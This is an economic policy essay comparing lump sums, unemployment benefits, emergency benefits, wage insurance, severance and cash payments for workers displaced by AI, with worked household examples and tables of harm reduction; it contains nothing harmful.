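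Gerard and Naritomi warn in their summary for the IGC, a research centre that works on growth in developing countries, that a lump sum could defeat the purpose of insuring displaced workers. Monthly severance payments that continue after the worker finds a new job would avoid much of the problem. They wouldn't give workers a reason to search longer, and they would make it harder to spend everything in the first few weeks. Many American employers already pay severance as continued salary. But monthly payments depend on the firm staying solvent, and someone with an urgent debt might need more of the money at the start, so a choice between monthly payments and a lump sum would be useful.

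### A year's search on a professional salary

The Californian programmer who spends $8,000 a month and has saved $24,000 would be in serious trouble if her search lasted a year. If she kept up her old spending, her savings would last four months, even with benefits of $1,950 a month. She would then live on the benefits alone for two months, until they stopped, and have no income for the last six.

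If she instead planned perfectly and spread her $35,700 in savings and benefits evenly over the year, she would have $2,975 a month and would have to cut her spending by 63% from the first day. The Danish households with at least two months' income in liquid wealth covered only 11% of their loss by cutting back, but the average Danish loss was 2.4 months' income over two years. Her loss would equal more than ten months' spending in one year, because her benefits are much lower and end much sooner.

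If she also had $37,500 of unused credit, a quarter of her old salary, she could spend $6,100 a month and cut her spending by less than a quarter. But she would then start her next job owing $37,500 plus interest, and if it paid 20% less than the old one, she might take years to clear the debt. A partner bringing home $4,000 a month would help more, because that income would cover half of the household's spending without debt.

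She also has to decide how much to cut before she knows how long the search will take. If she cut her spending to $5,000 a month at once, her money would last about seven months instead of four. She would have cut more than she needed to if she found work in the third month, and would still run out of money if she found it in the twelfth. With a $3,000 mortgage payment, even the perfect plan would fail, because $2,975 a month wouldn't cover the mortgage, let alone food.

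## The same money spent as benefits, wage insurance or cash

If savings and credit run out before the job search ends, a household needs money from elsewhere, and the timing of that money matters. Suppose a government can spend $7,200 on each displaced worker, enough to cover half of the earlier calculation's pay cut for two years.

As before, the household has no savings. Its income falls from $4,000 a month to $1,600 for six months, then to $1,000 for another year if the spell of unemployment is long. The new job pays $3,400 a month. At a γ of 1, an extra dollar is worth four times as much in a month on $1,000 as in a month on $4,000, 2.5 times as much on $1,600, and about 1.2 times as much on $3,400.

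### Three ways to spend $7,200

The government could pay the money as a lump sum at layoff. In the short spell, the household could spend an extra $1,200 in each of the six months without a wage, which would reduce the harm by 6 × ln(2,800/1,600), or 3.4 months of normal consumption. In the long spell, the household could save the money until its benefits ended and then spend an extra $600 a month for a year, which would reduce the harm by 12 × ln(1,600/1,000), or 5.6 months.

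Wage insurance would pay $300 a month for the first 24 months of the new job. It would reduce the harm by 24 × ln(3,700/3,400), or 2.0 months, whether the spell of unemployment is long or short. An emergency benefit of $600 a month for the year after regular benefits end would match the lump sum's reduction of 5.6 months in the long spell but pay nothing in the short one.

For a household that can spread its spending evenly, $7,200 is worth 2.1 to 2.2 months whenever the money arrives. Ruth would therefore have little reason to prefer one of these payments to another, but Joe would have a strong reason to.

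The emergency benefit costs nothing when the spell is short, so the government could pay more to those who need it. If one worker in four has the long spell, the same budget would pay each of those workers $2,400 a month. The average harm across all displaced workers would fall by 3.7 months, compared with 3.9 for the lump sum and 2.0 for wage insurance.

The lump sum does that well only if the household knows on the first day how long it will be out of work. If it knows only the odds, its best plan is to spend about $4,500 while regular benefits last and keep $2,700 in case they run out. The average then falls to 3.5 months, slightly less than for the emergency benefit.

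Raising benefits and extending them would do better than either. With the same $7,200 per worker, the government could add $600 a month to regular benefits and pay $1,200 a month for a year after those benefits end. The household would then have $2,200 a month for as long as the worker was unemployed.

| Use of $7,200 per displaced worker | Short spell | Long spell | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lump sum, length of spell known | 3.4 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
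| Lump sum, only the odds known | 3.1 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| Lump sum, spent in three months | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| $600 a month for a year from layoff, in or out of work | 2.9 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Emergency benefit of $2,400 a month | 0 | 14.7 | 3.7 |
| Higher and longer benefits | 1.9 | 11.4 | 4.3 |
| Wage insurance, same search time | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Wage insurance, search 17% shorter | 2.8 | 5.8 | 3.5 |

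The figures are reductions in harm, measured in months of normal consumption, with γ set to 1. With γ set to 2, the averages rise to 10.6 for higher and longer benefits, 8.5 for the emergency benefit and 7.8 for the lump sum when the household knows only the odds, but only to 2.3 for wage insurance with no change in search.

The comparison also depends on the share of workers with long spells of unemployment. If a fast shock left half the workers out of work for 18 months, the emergency benefit would average 4.7 months and the lump sum 4.1. If only one in ten were out that long, spending the whole budget on them would pay each $6,000 a month, more than their old wage, so some of the money would do more good elsewhere.

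Every worker in the example takes the same pay cut, but in reality about half take none, so wage insurance could pay the others twice as much. That would hardly change its average value, because a dollar is still worth only slightly more than usual to someone living on $3,400 a month. Larger pay cuts make more difference. For a worker whose pay fell by 40%, to $2,400, the same $300 a month would be worth 2.8 months instead of 2.0.

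Splitting the same budget among all adults would give each displaced worker much less. About 2.5 million Americans a year were displaced in 2023–25, so paying each of them $7,200 would cost roughly $18 billion a year. Divided among all adults, that is about $66 each.

### When people change how they search or spend

Each month that wage insurance cuts from the short spell replaces a month on $1,600 with a month on $3,400, which reduces the harm by another 0.75 months. If the worker found a job two months sooner, wage insurance would be worth 3.5 months in the short spell, slightly more than the lump sum. In the long spell, each month cut is worth 1.2 months, because the worker would otherwise be living on $1,000.

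If wage insurance shortened every search by 17%, as the American trade programme did, its average would rise from 2.0 to 3.5. Earlier returns to work would also reduce spending on regular benefits, and adding those savings to the payments would bring the average to 3.9. If searches shortened by only 4.4%, as in the Canadian trial, the average would be 2.4 before counting any savings. The choice between wage insurance and a lump sum therefore depends heavily on which result applies to workers displaced by AI. The measure also slightly overstates the value of wage insurance, because it counts only spending and ignores the effort of a harder search.

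A flat bonus for finding a job quickly is a simpler way to reward job search. Hyman and colleagues note that such bonuses raised employment much less than wage insurance did in American experiments, but the bonuses were only about a tenth as large. A flat bonus also gives no extra help to someone who has to take a much lower wage.

A household may spend a lump sum too fast. If it went on spending $4,000 a month, the money would last three months and be worth 2.7 months in either spell. If the money lasted only one month, it would be worth 1.7, less than the value of wage insurance that had no effect on search. Lump sums can also lengthen the search. An extra month out of work would reduce the value of a well-managed lump sum in the short spell from 3.4 months to 2.5.

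Gerard and Naritomi used a model fitted to their Brazilian records to compare three programmes that would cost the same if nobody changed how they looked for work. The first paid unemployment benefits for up to five months, the second paid a lump sum at layoff, and the third paid the same sum in five monthly instalments, which continued even if workers found a job. With the lump sum, spending jumped at first, but by the second month it was as low as with no help. The instalments kept spending steady for five months, though at a lower level than unemployment benefits did, because some of the money went to people already back at work.

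Unemployment benefits gave the best protection in that model but also delayed the return to work the most. Gerard and Naritomi point out that this delay can hurt workers as well as the fund. People who keep putting off their job search already search less than they would like, and benefits make it easier to put off.

The emergency benefit has the worst incentives. At $2,400 a month, it would leave the household with $3,400, the same as the new job pays, so the worker would gain nothing by taking the job. If recipients took one month longer to find work and the budget stayed the same, the average would fall from 3.7 months to 3.5. If they took three months longer, it would fall to 3.1. Longer job searches would lower the average more under higher and longer benefits for everyone, because more people receive them. If every worker took a month longer, that average would fall from 4.3 months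 to 3.3.

The 2025 version of Cohen and Ganong's *Disemployment Effects of Unemployment Insurance* estimates that for an average American worker, a 10% rise in the weekly benefit lengthens unemployment by 3.4%. At that rate, raising benefits from $1,600 to $2,200 would add about three weeks to a six-month search. Extending the duration of benefits by 10% adds another 2.3%, but this estimate is a poor guide to the effect of tripling it, which goes far beyond most of the changes economists have studied. If much of the longer search is a liquidity effect, as Chetty found, treating every extra week as a loss understates the value of benefits.

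### Why other measures rank the remedies differently

Economists often compare programmes by their marginal value of public funds, which is what recipients would pay for a programme divided by its net cost to the government after changes in taxes and other benefits. Equitable Growth's *Expanding eligibility for Unemployment Insurance helps low-income U.S. workers find better jobs* gives estimates of 0.43 to 1.03 for raising weekly benefits and 0.45 to 0.83 for extending them. Wage insurance does far better on this measure because the American programme seems to have saved the government more than it cost.

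Cohen and Ganong calculate that the best replacement rate for the United States is 28%, lower than the typical rate in every state. By the same method, the uncorrected estimates would have implied paying no benefits.

These results describe an average recipient, which is why they seem to contradict the table. Most unemployed people have a partner's pay, some savings or relatives who help, so their spending falls much less than that of the household with nothing. A dollar of benefits is worth less to them but costs the government the same. Higher benefits can therefore be an excellent use of money for Joe even if they are a poor one for the average recipient. Policymakers who can't tell which recipients are like Joe have to decide how much to spend on people who don't need the money in order to reach those who do.

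### What each design covers

| | Whom it reaches | When money arrives | Part of the loss it covers | Effect on job search | Proof that AI was the cause | Speed of administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular unemployment benefits | Employees with enough recent earnings who apply | After the state approves the claim | Up to 26 weeks without a wage in most states | Lengthens it | Not needed | Offices exist but struggle in a surge |
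| Emergency benefits | People who have used up regular benefits | Around month seven, if a trigger has fired | Long spells | Lengthens it | Not needed unless limited to AI | Fast if automatic, slow if Congress must act |
| Wage insurance | People who take a lower-paid job | After the new job starts | Part of the pay cut, usually for two years | Shortens it | Not needed if it covers all layoffs | Slower, since it needs records of both wages |
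| Severance | Laid-off staff, mostly of large firms | At layoff | Any, until the money runs out | Lengthens it somewhat | Not needed | Fast unless the firm is bankrupt |
| Cash to everyone | All adults | Every month | Any, but only a small part of a high wage | Reduces work a little | Not needed, though a trigger might measure AI's effects | Fast once payments are running |
| Own savings | People who have had time to save | At once | Mainly the time between jobs | Little effect | Not needed | Immediate |

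Severance is partly a crude form of wage insurance. In *Compensating displaced workers* (2024), Parsons points out that displaced workers' pay cuts, like severance, usually grow with years of service. These cuts average 25% for Americans displaced after more than 20 years in a job. But severance depends on the expected loss rather than the actual one, so two clerks with the same service get the same cheque even if one finds an equally good job in a week and the other never works again.

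### Four workers

A 58-year-old clerical worker who earns $800 a week and has been with her firm for 22 years would receive $17,600 in severance at a week's pay per year of service, if her employer offers any. Half-pay benefits for 26 weeks would add $10,400. If she then found a job at $600 a week, wage insurance on the trade programme's terms would add another $10,000.

But she may not find another job, as many displaced workers her age don't. If she stayed out of work until 62, when she could first claim a Social Security retirement pension, she would lose about $166,000 in wages. Regular benefits would replace 6% of that, and wage insurance would replace none of it. Even another year on the $2,400 emergency benefit would bring the total replaced to less than a quarter. She needs income until she reaches pension age, and long-lasting benefits come closest to providing it.

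Severance would probably delay her return to work less than it would delay some other workers' return. Basten, Fagereng and Telle's *Cash-on-Hand and the Duration of Job Search* studied a Norwegian severance payment that begins at age 50 and is typically worth 1.2 months' earnings. The payment lowered the share of people back in work after a year by seven percentage points, but it had no such effect on women. Unlike a younger worker, she could also usually draw on her employer's retirement plan without the 10% early-withdrawal penalty, because Americans who leave a job at 55 or later are generally exempt from it.

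For a software developer with a $3,000 monthly mortgage payment, the $7,200 lump sum would cover less than two and a half months. The maximum unemployment benefit in Florida or California would not cover a full payment. Under the minimum standards in the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, she could get around $4,300 a month in a state with an average wage of $1,500 a week, which would leave $1,300 after the mortgage.

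Wage insurance would help her only if it dropped the trade programme's salary limit. Even then, if her pay fell from $150,000 to $120,000, payments of half the difference would reach the $10,000 cap in eight months. A loan would suit her better than it would suit the clerk. If a public lender covered six months of mortgage payments, she would owe $18,000, which she could repay without interest at $150 a month over ten years. The public would pay only for the interest and the defaults. But if AI had permanently halved what developers earn, the loan would only delay the sale of the house.

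Most of these remedies pay nothing to a contractor such as the freelance translator. The jobseeker's allowance in the 2025 unemployment insurance bill would pay her $6,500 over 26 weeks. If she used to live on $4,000 a month and her income had fallen to $1,000, that would reduce the harm by 4.4 months. This is a larger reduction than the full $7,200 produces on average under any design in the first table, because she starts with so little.

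There is some evidence that covering more people is good value. Equitable Growth compared low-income workers just above and just below Washington state's threshold for benefits, which is 680 hours of work in the previous year. Over two years, those who received benefits worked about 15 more full-time weeks and earned roughly $14,000 more. The marginal value of public funds was about 2.5, far above the estimates for larger or longer benefits. The recipients were employees who also got job-search help, so freelancers might gain less.

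Paying contractors according to their actual losses would be harder. A tax return shows a fall in income only after the year has ended, and a freelancer can exaggerate the fall by moving an invoice from December to January. A flat allowance avoids both problems, though $1,083 would be only a small help to a translator who used to earn $8,000 a month.

A graduate who never found a first job has not been displaced, but AI may still be why he is out of work. The jobseeker's allowance or a universal payment would help with his rent but not give him the experience that employers want. Equitable Growth cites research showing that people who can't get a job when they enter the labour market earn less for years afterwards. A subsidised first job might therefore help him more than the same money paid as an allowance.

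### Combinations that fill the gaps

Unemployment benefits and wage insurance work well together because one stops when the other starts. They also have opposite effects on how long people search for work, so splitting the money between them is a hedge against not knowing how people will respond. If the government spent half of the $7,200 on higher and longer benefits and half on wage insurance of $150 a month, the harm would fall by 3.5 months on average, assuming the two effects on search cancel out. Spending everything on benefits would reduce the harm by 4.3 months if nobody searched longer, but by 3.3 months if everyone searched for an extra month.

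Wage insurance also fixes the emergency benefit's worst flaw, which is that it can leave workers no better off for taking a job. A worker on $2,400 a month gains nothing by taking the $3,400 job, but would gain $300 a month if wage insurance covered half of the pay cut. Lowering the emergency benefit gradually would help too.

Severance is most useful in the first few weeks, while the state is still deciding on a claim. Parsons would make it part of the public unemployment system, so that workers would still be paid if their employer went bankrupt. He would also give long-serving workers more severance and a lower weekly benefit, because their next job will probably pay less and a high benefit might discourage them from taking it. That makes sense for someone who will find work within a few months and can make a large payment last, but it is risky for the 58-year-old clerk, who might be out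 of work for years. Monthly instalments would reduce the risk, with little disadvantage to people who would have planned well with a lump sum.

Kling proposed pairing wage insurance with personal accounts and estimated that his plan could reduce the share of laid-off workers who take very large pay cuts from 14% to 7%. But *How should job displacement wage losses be insured?* explains why savings accounts are a poor substitute for insurance when a large loss is unlikely. In its example, each household would need to save $7,200 to cover $600 a month in a long spell. If one in four households had a long spell, an insurance fund could provide the same cover for $1,800 per household.

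Citing the patchwork of new schemes in the pandemic, NELP argues that Congress should reform unemployment insurance itself rather than build another system on top of it. A displaced worker shouldn't have to apply separately for regular benefits, an AI supplement, wage insurance and a loan. One claim could cover all four, since the state already holds the wage records that the first three require.

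Brookings sorts responses to AI into "brakes" that slow the automation of jobs, "steers" that influence what employers and workers do, "buffers" that limit hardship, and "shifts" such as public ownership of AI wealth. It argues that they complement one another because they address different problems. The $7,200 pays only for buffers, but how much it helps depends partly on the other responses. If a fast shock raised the share of workers with long spells without work from a quarter to a half, the average harm would rise by 3.7 months. A brake or steer that prevented that increase would help displaced workers as much as the whole emergency benefit, though slower automation would impose costs on everyone else.
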